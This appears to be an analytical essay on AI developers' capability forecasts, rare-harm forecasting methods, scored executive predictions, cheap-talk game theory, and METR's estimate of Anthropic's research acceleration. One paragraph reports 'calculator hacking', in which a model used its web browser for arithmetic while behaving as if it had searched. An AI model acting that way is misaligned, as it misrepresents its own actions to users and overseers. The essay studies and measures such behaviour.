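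Better methods are reducing forecasting errors. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to extend the performance curves of other models, and its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, against 3.56% for a standard formula. Patel and colleagues gave models worked solutions written by stronger models and measured how well they predicted each token. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still recognise the crucial steps in a solution, so a developer can measure progress before the model's score starts to rise. The method raised the correlation with test scores from 0.36 to 0.81. It also roughly halved the error of forecasts made from early in a training run across an 18-fold increase in compute. An 18-fold increase is still small by industry standards, since Llama 3's largest model used almost 50 times the compute of Llama 2's.

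### Forecasting rare harmful behaviour

A developer tests a model on thousands of queries, but the released model may answer billions. If a harmful response occurs once in a million answers, a test of 1,000 answers has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing it, while a billion answers will contain about 1,000 cases.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly from Anthropic, tackled this by estimating how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer, even if it had not yet produced one. They found that the highest probability in a sample of queries rises in a regular way as the sample grows. Its negative logarithm shrinks by about the same fraction with every tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 0.01% chance of producing harm and the worst of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. The negative logarithm has fallen by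 a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Two more falls of a quarter bring it to 3.9, so the worst of 100,000 queries should have about a 2% chance.

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is impressive for events that may never have occurred in the test, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety decision. The method also assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, but people who want to misuse a model will change their wording until something works.

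In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that even innocent rewordings of a query can change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They measured very small chances by altering a model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, then correcting for the alteration. If the altered model gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to give those same answers, the original's rate is about 1 in 10,000. With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate a rate so low that 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answers.

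OpenAI has compared such forecasts with what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes. Across several releases, when the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, were correct 54% of the time on the same categories.

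The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, an assumption much like the no-change formula that Goodhart and Lim recommended to central banks. The simulation beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed substantially, but a developer doesn't know in advance which categories those will be.

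All these methods for rare behaviour need a trained model to test, so they can help a developer decide whether to release a model but cannot forecast its safety before training.

### The developer's informational advantage

A developer has unreleased models, internal test results and usage logs, and it knows how much compute it has planned for the next training run. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that, for its first Frontier Risk Report, METR needed access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies were using them.

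Williams and colleagues provide a rare measurement of part of this advantage. They repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, in place of recent ChatGPT traffic. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 1.75 with the private data and 2.44 with the public data. The full advantage is larger than this moderate gap, because both sets of forecasts used models that outsiders could not have tested before release.

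Usage data can show how much AI performance on benchmarks differs from performance in ordinary work. The writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI with outsiders' extrapolations from benchmarks in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The measures differ, so some of the gap may come from how each side defines a task, but outsiders could not have found the gap without the companies' data.

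However, private evidence does not always settle the question. Much of what Anthropic showed METR for its October assessment had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

A developer's advantage from inside knowledge probably fades at different speeds for different kinds of information. Knowledge of an unreleased model is most useful in the months before release, after which anyone can test the model. Knowledge of compute plans may stay useful for a year or more, because data centres take time to build. Neither helps a developer predict which training methods its researchers will invent later, and those methods can change how capable a model a given amount of compute can produce. As with forecasts of interest rates, inside knowledge should help most over short horizons.

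### A planned run or a calendar date

A scaling law predicts approximately what a model's loss will be if the developer trains it in a given way with a given amount of compute. Forecasting that an ability will arrive by a certain date also requires knowing when the developer will have the compute and how quickly its methods will improve.

Suppose a developer knows that a skill will appear at 100 times its present effective compute, a measure that counts better methods as extra compute. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, the skill will appear in 3.3 years. If the pace doubles, to sixteenfold a year, it will appear in 1.7 years. The forecast of the compute needed is correct in both cases, but a date based on the wrong growth rate would be off by more than a year and a half.

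Growth rates change. METR tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. METR's older estimate, according to *METR Time Horizons*, was that this length doubled every seven months, while Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months. Going from five-hour to 40-hour tasks takes three doublings, which is 21 months at the older rate and 12 at the newer one.

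If a developer postpones a training run, its dated forecast may turn out wrong while its conditional forecast remains untested. A conditional forecast is therefore a fairer test of technical understanding, but outsiders can grade it only if the developer discloses the compute and methods it assumed.

Dates are even harder to predict when AI speeds up its own development. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Progress that would have taken two years at the old pace would take about 18 months at 1.3 times that pace and 8 months at 3 times, even if the new pace stayed constant.

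## How have developers' dated forecasts turned out?

Between 2023 and 2025, leading developers and their executives made the fourteen dated forecasts scored below. Six have come true, three have failed, four are not yet due and one cannot be scored. This record may be less respectable than it looks, because the developers themselves graded four of the six successes, while outsiders graded all three failures.

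### The scoring rules

This section includes only forecasts that give a date or refer to something that will soon have one, such as a company's next model. Each entry records how the forecaster defined the prediction, when they published that definition, and who judged the outcome. A forecast is a "hit" if the event happened in time, a "miss" if it didn't, and "open" if it hasn't happened yet but the deadline hasn't passed. It is "unscorable" if it is worded so that no evidence could settle it.

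The date a target was defined matters because developers can change the definition after seeing the results. Many of these forecasts are also hedged, calling something "plausible" or saying that it "may" happen, so a correct one shows less about the forecaster's judgement than a correct firm forecast would.

These are forecasts that journalists, podcasters and critics thought worth repeating, and several come from the convenience sample that Taylor collected in *2025 in AI predictions*. Taylor found that forecasts about 2025 had mostly overestimated AI, but noted that people who expect striking progress are more likely to make striking near-term predictions. These forecasts therefore can't show how often developers are right in general.

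### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, Altman thought it "plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). Before the deadline, Heaven interviewed Pachocki for *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* and described a system that could independently handle tasks that take a person a few days. When OpenAI said on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the goal, it defined the system as working "under human direction". "Independently" may have been Heaven's word rather than OpenAI's, but it would have set a harder test.

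OpenAI did publish a good deal of evidence. In mid-August its research organisation ran 3.1 workdays of AI agents for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Researchers also ran more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI noted that its compute supply had grown too.

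The 3.1 figure counts how long agents ran, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the total. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, read too much into the figure by describing it as more than three days of research output for each human day.

The success rates relate more directly to the forecast. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and success generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty. But over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a minimal share of what the agents produced.

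The need for help compounds over tasks that take a few days. If an agent had an independent 50% chance of getting through each six-hour stretch unaided, it would finish without help only about 6% (0.5⁴) of tasks lasting three eight-hour days. Human interns need help too, and the phrase "under human direction" allows for it.

The intern forecast came true under the September definition. The October announcement also referred to meaningfully accelerating OpenAI's researchers, but the evidence for that is weaker. OpenAI wrote that its findings were consistent with many staff members' impression that agents were doing this, but warned that overall progress probably would not keep pace with its usage figures.

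### Ninety per cent of the code

On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a question about AI and jobs at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He predicted that "in three to six months" there would be a world where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that within twelve months AI might be writing essentially all of it (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He did not say whose code he meant or how to count it.

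The six months ended on 10 September. That month Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei replied that it was true of many teams but "not uniformly".

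Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at an AI safety nonprofit, set out these exchanges in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* and compared them with what Anthropic employees had told him. The answer depends heavily on what counts:

| What counts as "the code" | AI's share in autumn 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Code that software companies everywhere put into use | 20–25% | Miss |
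| Code that Anthropic staff merged into shared codebases | About 50% | Miss |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that staff ran once | Probably closer to 90% than 50% | Unclear |
| Merged code on Anthropic's most automated teams | About 90% | Hit |

The figure in the first row is weakly sourced. Journalists at The Information got it by asking Claude, Anthropic's own model, which drew on industry surveys and gave Amodei an F. But the forecast would still be a miss unless the true share were several times higher. Amodei was answering a question about jobs across the economy, so the first row also matches the most natural reading of what he said. The forecast missed even on Greenblatt's more generous reading, which considers only merged code at Anthropic.

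The forecast was not far off. Greenblatt expected Anthropic to reach the predicted level nine to fifteen months after the forecast, between December 2025 and June 2026. In January 2026, the head of Anthropic's coding tool said he had written no code himself for more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). By June, Amodei (2026) had written in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI produced most of the code at major AI companies.

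Greenblatt also estimated how much the miss should count against Amodei. Amodei's wording suggested about a 65% chance of success within six months, and so a 35% chance of failure. Greenblatt had expected failure, and he thought his own forecast would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit, which is a modest amount of evidence. A forecast beats another by one bit when it gave twice the probability to what actually happened, here about 70% instead of 35%.

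He was more troubled by Amodei's reluctance to admit the miss. In early 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that the prediction had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic. He also called 90% of lines "a very weak criterion" and estimated the overall speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15–20%.

The two numbers are compatible. If an engineer spends 30% of their time writing code and AI does 90% of that work without taking up any of the engineer's time, the job still takes 73% of the original hours, so the engineer works about 1.4 times as fast. The company's other bottlenecks, such as waiting for experiments to run, would reduce the gain further. So even if the forecast had come true on time, it would have been weak evidence of how much AI was speeding up AI development.

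### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic's boldest forecast also dates from March 2025, when the company was advising the White House on AI policy. It wrote on its website that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. In the document it submitted, it made the weaker claim that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". That same month, Amodei, its chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields was two, three or maybe four years away, and that he was 70 or 80% confident.

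Amodei defined powerful AI in a 2024 essay. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could do anything a person can do through a computer, and could work on its own for days or weeks. Millions of copies could run at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

The description is vivid but hard to test. In November 2025, writing for Redwood Research, Greenblatt turned it into three abilities. The AI would have to:

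- automate AI research and development fully, or nearly so, without slowing it down
- do nearly all the remote scientific work of any one company or laboratory, in most fields
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

The forecast would be clearly false if AI systems obviously had none of these abilities by the start of July 2027. Greenblatt interpreted Anthropic as giving the forecast about a 50% chance of coming true. He gave it about 6%, mainly because it required progress much faster than existing trends.

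He also worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to see what should happen on the way:

| Date | How much faster research engineers work | What AI can do inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Not given here | Nearly all research engineering |
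| February 2027 | Not given here | Nearly all AI research and development |

Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to look roughly like the March 2026 row. What happened seems to fall between the two. OpenAI's agents needed help with most of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed, so they were far from handling months of work alone. But METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, while Greenblatt had thought that making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. Other causes, such as more compute, may explain part of the doubling, but he probably expected too little from 2026.

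AI has gone further in mathematics. Amodei's essay gave proving unsolved theorems as an example of what powerful AI could do. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This result meets one part of the definition of powerful AI, but Claude worked with a person, and the definition also covers most other fields.

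Amodei's dates have slipped. In early 2026 he told Patel it was "very clear" that the country of geniuses had not arrived, and that he had a 50/50 hunch it would take one to three more years. In June he wrote that it would likely arrive if scaling laws held for another year or two. The middle of the June range is around the end of 2027, about a year later than his original forecast.

As of December 2026, the forecast is unresolved. Anthropic's recent statements don't suggest that the company thinks it has powerful AI, since it said in November that its case for having met its AI research threshold depended on future models. Even if Greenblatt had seen engineers working three times faster by June 2026, he would have raised his estimate for early 2027 only to about 15%. If the forecast fails, that alone won't show that the forecaster was poorly calibrated, because someone who gives many things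 a 50% chance should expect to be wrong about half of them.

### Warnings at short notice

Developers have also warned that a model would soon cross a capability threshold. In February 2025 Anthropic said there was a substantial chance that its next model would need the safeguards of ASL-3, the third level in its safety framework. Amodei said in March that a model at this level could let an unskilled person do things with dangerous biological materials that would otherwise require something like a PhD in virology. He thought Anthropic might reach that level "this year". The company released its next major model, Claude Opus 4, with ASL-3 safeguards in May.

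In June 2025 OpenAI said it expected its coming models to reach its framework's "high" level for biology, and it applied that level to ChatGPT Agent in July. It gave a similar but more hedged warning about cybersecurity in December, and rated GPT-5.3-Codex "high" in that area in February 2026. Kahn reports that by September GPT-6 Astra had become the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, one level above "high".

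All three warnings came true within about three months. But Anthropic and OpenAI both raised their biology safeguards as a precaution, without establishing that their models were as dangerous as they had warned. The company that issued the warning therefore also decided the outcome, much like a central bank forecasting its own next rate decision. If capabilities keep rising, a warning that a model will cross some threshold will eventually come true, so the useful information is in the timing.

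These warnings may have been partly reports of what the companies were already seeing. A model that comes out in July is normally in testing by June. OpenAI had preliminary evidence of Astra's critical cyber abilities on 7 August, a few weeks before it began to release the model.

### The wider record

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in 2024 that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human in 2025. Taylor rated this forecast "mostly false", though AI's uneven abilities made it hard to judge. In 2025 Musk predicted that digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", would arrive that year or "next year for sure". The deadline for that forecast is the end of December 2026.

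Altman wrote at the start of 2025 that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. A year later, Newport concluded in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that they had not.

The two forecasts from Google DeepMind differ in how they specify artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. In 2025 its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a demanding test. AI would have to come up with something like a new Riemann hypothesis, or derive relativity from what Einstein knew, which he thought was three to five years away. The proof of the existing Riemann hypothesis doesn't meet that test. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, gave a 50% chance of AGI within three years. A common way to score a probability is to square its difference from the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens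 and 0 if it doesn't. Legg's forecast will score 0.25 either way, so it will be informative only alongside other forecasts.

Some forecasts have been too cautious. In 2025 OpenAI expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. The Riemann proof arrived well before 2028. In 2023 Amodei told Patel to expect that within about three years, systems would be hard to tell apart from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel agreed in 2026 that Amodei had been right but found the result unsatisfying, because he had assumed such a system could also do much of the work in offices.

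| Forecast | Definition published | Graded by | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023: an hour's humanlike conversation in about three years | With the forecast | Patel | Hit |
| Musk, 2024: AI smarter than any single human in 2025 | With the forecast, but no test | Taylor | Miss |
| Altman, January 2025: agents may join the workforce in 2025 | With the forecast, but no measure | Newport | Miss |
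| Anthropic, February 2025: next model may need ASL-3 | Before the forecast | Anthropic | Hit |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code within six months | Never clearly | Redwood Research, Taylor; Amodei disagrees | Miss |
| Anthropic, March 2025: powerful AI by early 2027 | 2024 essay; Greenblatt's test, November 2025 | Nobody yet | Open |
| OpenAI, June 2025: coming models high in biology | Before the forecast | OpenAI | Hit |
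| OpenAI, October 2025: research intern by September 2026 | With the verdict | OpenAI | Hit |
| OpenAI, 2025: very small discoveries in 2026 | Never clearly | Settled by public results | Hit, far too low |
| OpenAI, December 2025: coming models may be high in cyber | Before the forecast | OpenAI | Hit |
| Musk, 2025: superintelligence by the end of 2026 | With the forecast | Nobody yet | Open |
| Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, 2025: AI that acts over "infinitely long time horizons" by the end of 2026 | With the forecast | Nobody could | Unscorable |
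| Hassabis, 2025: AI that invents major scientific conjectures in three to five years | With the forecast | Nobody yet | Open |
| Legg, 2025: 50% chance of AGI within three years | Not given with the forecast | Nobody yet | Open |

### Did short notice make the difference?

All three threshold warnings were hits, compared with three of the other six settled forecasts. This fits central banks' better record on short-range forecasts, but the sample is tiny. Three forecasts picked at random from these nine would all be hits about 24% of the time, so the warnings' better record could be due to chance.

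The length of the notice also cannot fully explain why some forecasts came true and others did not. Amodei's 90% forecast looked no more than six months ahead and did not come true, while his three-year forecast about conversation did. The warnings were also easier to get right because they concerned models that the companies were probably already building or testing, the thresholds were in writing beforehand, and each company decided for itself when a model had reached one. The 90% forecast, by contrast, depended on the habits of programmers at thousands of firms.

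A fair test would count every warning a developer issued, including any that came to nothing, and every threshold its models crossed without warning. Developers can also remove a threshold. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk categories in April 2025, so nobody could then score a forecast about whether its models would reach the "high" level for persuasion.

### What outsiders predicted

Developers who forecast rapid progress and turn out to be right may simply be following trends that anyone can see. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped to review a survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would be at the end of 2025. Most of those with AI experience were fairly new to the field, and the respondents' median forecasts were:

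| Measure | Starting value in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research problems (1 = expert reference) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software fixes | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard maths | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

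On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast was off by an average of 10 points in a year when the scores rose by 26 to 48 points. That is a good result for people without access to unreleased models, although some answered after OpenAI had announced o3, which had already raised two of the scores. The comparison slightly favors outsiders, because a median cancels out many individual mistakes and a chief executive's forecast is just one opinion. Even so, correctly predicting fast progress on benchmarks in 2025 doesn't show that a developer knew anything the public didn't.

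Outsiders did much worse on revenue, where the companies should have had an advantage from their own sales data. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure. Even from the correct figure, which Epoch AI puts at about $6.4 billion, revenue grew almost fivefold, when many respondents had expected it to double or triple.

Individual outsiders also make mistakes in both directions. Cotra, who came third in the survey, was too optimistic about most of the benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue. At the start of 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research and development by the end of the year, and thought AI probably still couldn't write a publishable paper for a top mathematics journal from scratch. The Riemann proof had a human collaborator, but it suggests that the second forecast was too cautious. The annual State of AI Report, also an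 outsider, has graded 69 of its own predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Counting only full hits, its rate of 48% is lower than the developers' six out of nine, but a forecaster can raise its hit rate by choosing easier questions, and nobody has given both groups the same ones.

OpenAI's forecast of its own biology risk rating is the best evidence here that inside knowledge helped. Survey respondents gave a 30% chance that the rating would rise to high during 2025, partly because they underestimated how much a model could help someone without expertise. In June, OpenAI predicted the rise, and it happened within weeks. But OpenAI had about six more months of evidence than the respondents, which may explain some of its advantage.

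## When can a forecaster who gains from being believed be informative?

A forecaster that gains from being believed can still be informative if it and its audience want roughly the same thing. But its forecasts will have to be less precise than its knowledge allows, and in the standard model the biggest claims are the least precise.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much information a speaker can convey through cheap talk, meaning messages that the speaker gives up nothing by sending and that the listener cannot check at the time. In its model, the speaker knows something the listener does not and sends a message. The listener then makes a decision that affects them both.

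### Why exact numbers fail

Suppose the truth, θ, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener wants an estimate, a, as close to θ as possible, and the speaker wants that estimate to be 0.05 too high:

listener's loss = (a − θ)²

speaker's loss = (a − θ − 0.05)²

Exact figures never acquire a stable meaning, because the speaker exaggerates more each time the listener corrects for the exaggeration. For example, a speaker who knows the truth is 0.40 may want the listener to believe 0.45. If the listener takes figures at face value, the speaker says 0.45. If the listener subtracts 0.05, the speaker says 0.50, and if the listener then subtracts 0.10, the speaker says 0.55.

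A biased speaker can still be informative by reporting rough ranges. Suppose the speaker says only "low", "middle" or "high", and the listener takes the midpoint of the range. The speaker will report the correct range if, when the truth lies exactly on a boundary, they like the messages on either side equally. That requires each range to be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, a difference of 0.2 here. If the lowest range has width w, then w + (w + 0.2) + (w + 0.4) = 1, so w is 0.133 and the boundaries lie at 0.133 and 0.467. Four messages would require 4w + 1.2 = 1, which would make w negative, so this speaker can use at most three.

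The speaker doesn't exaggerate because the top range is so wide. Suppose the truth is 0.45 and the speaker would like an estimate of 0.50. Saying "middle" leads to an estimate of 0.30, which is 0.20 too low, while saying "high" leads to 0.733, which is 0.233 too high. The speaker says "middle" because it misses by less.

A larger bias leaves fewer usable messages:

| Speaker's bias | Most messages possible | Width of lowest range | Width of highest range | Listener's typical error (root mean square) |
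|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

If the speaker only ever sends one message, it conveys no information. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give directly opposed interests as another case in which talk conveys nothing useful. In this model, talk is also uninformative when the speaker wants the estimate to be as high as possible whatever the truth, because that speaker would always pick the most impressive message. A company that only wants to look advanced therefore cannot inform anyone by words alone. It must also care, at least somewhat, that its audience does not overestimate its systems.

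The bias doesn't help the speaker, since the listener's estimates are right on average. With a bias of 0.05, the speaker's average loss is 0.0184, but it would be only 0.0025 if the speaker could commit to telling the exact truth and the listener believed it. A biased speaker can therefore gain by letting somebody check its claims.

Two extensions of the basic model change its conclusions slightly. Lying usually carries a penalty, such as a lawsuit or a lost reputation. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, found that such penalties lead speakers to reveal more information, but speakers still inflate their claims, and those with the most to report still cluster at the highest claims. Pei (2015), in *Communication with endogenous information acquisition*, let the speaker choose what to find out before speaking, where finding out takes resources. An upwardly biased speaker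 can then be more precise when recommending a larger action. Developers choose which tests to run, so a bold claim that rests on a purpose-built test may deserve more trust than the basic model implies.

### Vague central banks and competent ones

The economist Jeremy Stein applied the model to the Federal Reserve in *Cheap Talk and the Fed* (1989). The Fed wants markets to know roughly what it intends, but it can also gain by shifting their expectations. Markets can therefore believe an imprecise statement of its goals, but not an exact one. On this account, a vague statement is sometimes the most informative one a central bank can credibly make, and demanding exact figures may produce untrustworthy ones.

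In *Competence Implies Credibility* (2007), Giuseppe Moscarini argued that people can believe more precise announcements from a better-informed central bank, even if the bank is no less tempted to mislead them.

Suppose that the speaker in the example above has only a weak clue about θ, so its best guess always falls between 0.4 and 0.6. Its bias is still 0.05, so the second of two ranges would have to be 0.2 wider than the first. The whole span is only 0.2, which leaves no room for a second range. This speaker therefore can't convey anything, although a well-informed speaker with the same bias could send three different messages.

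This makes developers' distant forecasts especially weak, because a company knows less about its own models the further ahead it forecasts but may still have as much to gain from being believed.

### Who rewards which forecast

A developer's bias depends on who is listening:

| Audience | What it may do if it believes AI capability is high | Likely pull on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Pay more for a share of the company | Up |
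| Recruits | Join the company that seems to be ahead | Up |
| People who enforce a safety framework | Demand more safeguards and outside review | Down |
| Legislators | Pass rules sooner | Up if the developer wants the rules, down if it fears them |
| Rival developers | Copy the methods or speed up | Towards saying little |

The strength of each pull can change. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), crossing the threshold for automated AI research calls for ambitious security projects, detailed logging of all critical development work and a Risk Report with external review. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but it does not promise to adopt them on its own. Crossing the threshold therefore burdens Anthropic less than it could have under the earlier policy, so the downward pull on its forecasts is weaker.

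It is hardest to tell which way a developer's incentives push its forecasts when the audience is legislators. A company that asks for regulation has a stronger case if danger looks close, so an alarming forecast may serve its interests. But such a forecast may also scare off customers or bring rules the company dislikes. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei urged AI companies to slow down because their systems were doing more and more of the work of creating their successors. He wanted rules and his forecast was alarming, but this does not prove that one caused the other.

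Several audiences often hear the same statement, and this can make it more honest. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons analysed the situation in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989). Here is an illustration with invented payoffs, for a developer deciding whether to say that its next model will be highly capable:

| Developer's payoff if the audience believes the claim | Claim is true | Claim is false |
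|---|---|---|
| Investors | +5 | +2 |
| Regulators | −3 | −3 |
| Both together | +2 | −1 |

In private, the developer would make the claim to investors whether or not it was true and would always deny it to regulators, so neither audience would learn anything. In public, the developer gains from making the claim only if it is true, so both audiences can believe it.

This works only if the developer's loss from regulators believing the claim is neither too large nor too small. If the loss were 6 instead of 3, the developer would always deny the claim, and if it were 1, the developer would always make it. Farrell and Gibbons showed that adding an audience can also prevent communication that would have worked in private. And a second audience doesn't keep the developer honest if the developer can tell each audience something different.

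The speed-up of AI research is an unusually good test of these ideas because every audience cares about the same number. Investors may see a doubling of the pace as evidence of a commercial lead, while under Anthropic's policy it counts as a sign of danger.

### February 2026: a sound conclusion from weak evidence

Anthropic argued in its February Risk Report that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR agreed with that conclusion but not with the argument for it. Much of its criticism concerned a survey of Anthropic's own staff about the model's abilities. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating it fully.

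METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the evidence in the Risk Report alone. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. A reader who had only the Risk Report could not have known whether Anthropic's reassurance was well founded or correct by luck.

METR recommended that Anthropic use better surveys and more leading indicators, which are measures that change before the outcome does. A dispute over one such indicator followed in August.

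### August 2026: just under two

The doubling that triggers Anthropic's threshold is demanding, because the new rate must be twice both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it had sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity is different and easier, because doubling the inputs to research need not double its output.

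The public August Risk Report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. According to Brinsa, the private version put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's figure of 1.97 came from one of the leading indicators in the private version. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

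The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best guess, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the company believed it to be false. But like a single broad message in the cheap talk model, the sentence covered both an acceleration of 1.3 and one of 1.97, so it left unclear how close Anthropic was to the threshold, which was the fact that mattered most. "Slightly below two, and possibly above" would have been just as cautious and far more useful.

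METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low. Its objection was about early warning, which a threshold gives only if readers learn when the company is near it.

### METR's own estimate

METR then made its own estimate. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It did not ask to test the unreleased models and relied on Anthropic's records of them.

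Most of the team settled on an acceleration of about two, for well-specified tasks. The figures behind that judgement spread widely:

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt's earlier expectation for 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 |
| Anthropic's public Risk Report, August | Below 2 |
| METR's calculation from a leading indicator in the private report | 1.97 |
| Anthropic's published notes on Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 |
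| METR's main benchmark analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same analysis under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's analysis with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The benchmark rows use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how hard the tests are. METR said most alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the range from 1.1 to 2.9 is a better guide to what can be concluded from the benchmarks.

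Including the latest of the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos model, and had otherwise kept its old pace. The unreleased models make that argument hard to defend.

However, METR's "twice as fast" is measured differently from the doubling in Anthropic's rule. METR compared the new pace with Anthropic's pace from March 2024 to October 2025, part of which was relatively slow. The rule also requires a comparison with the fastest sustained pace. If that pace had been 1.2 times METR's baseline, for example, a doubling by METR's measure would be a 1.67-fold acceleration by Anthropic's.

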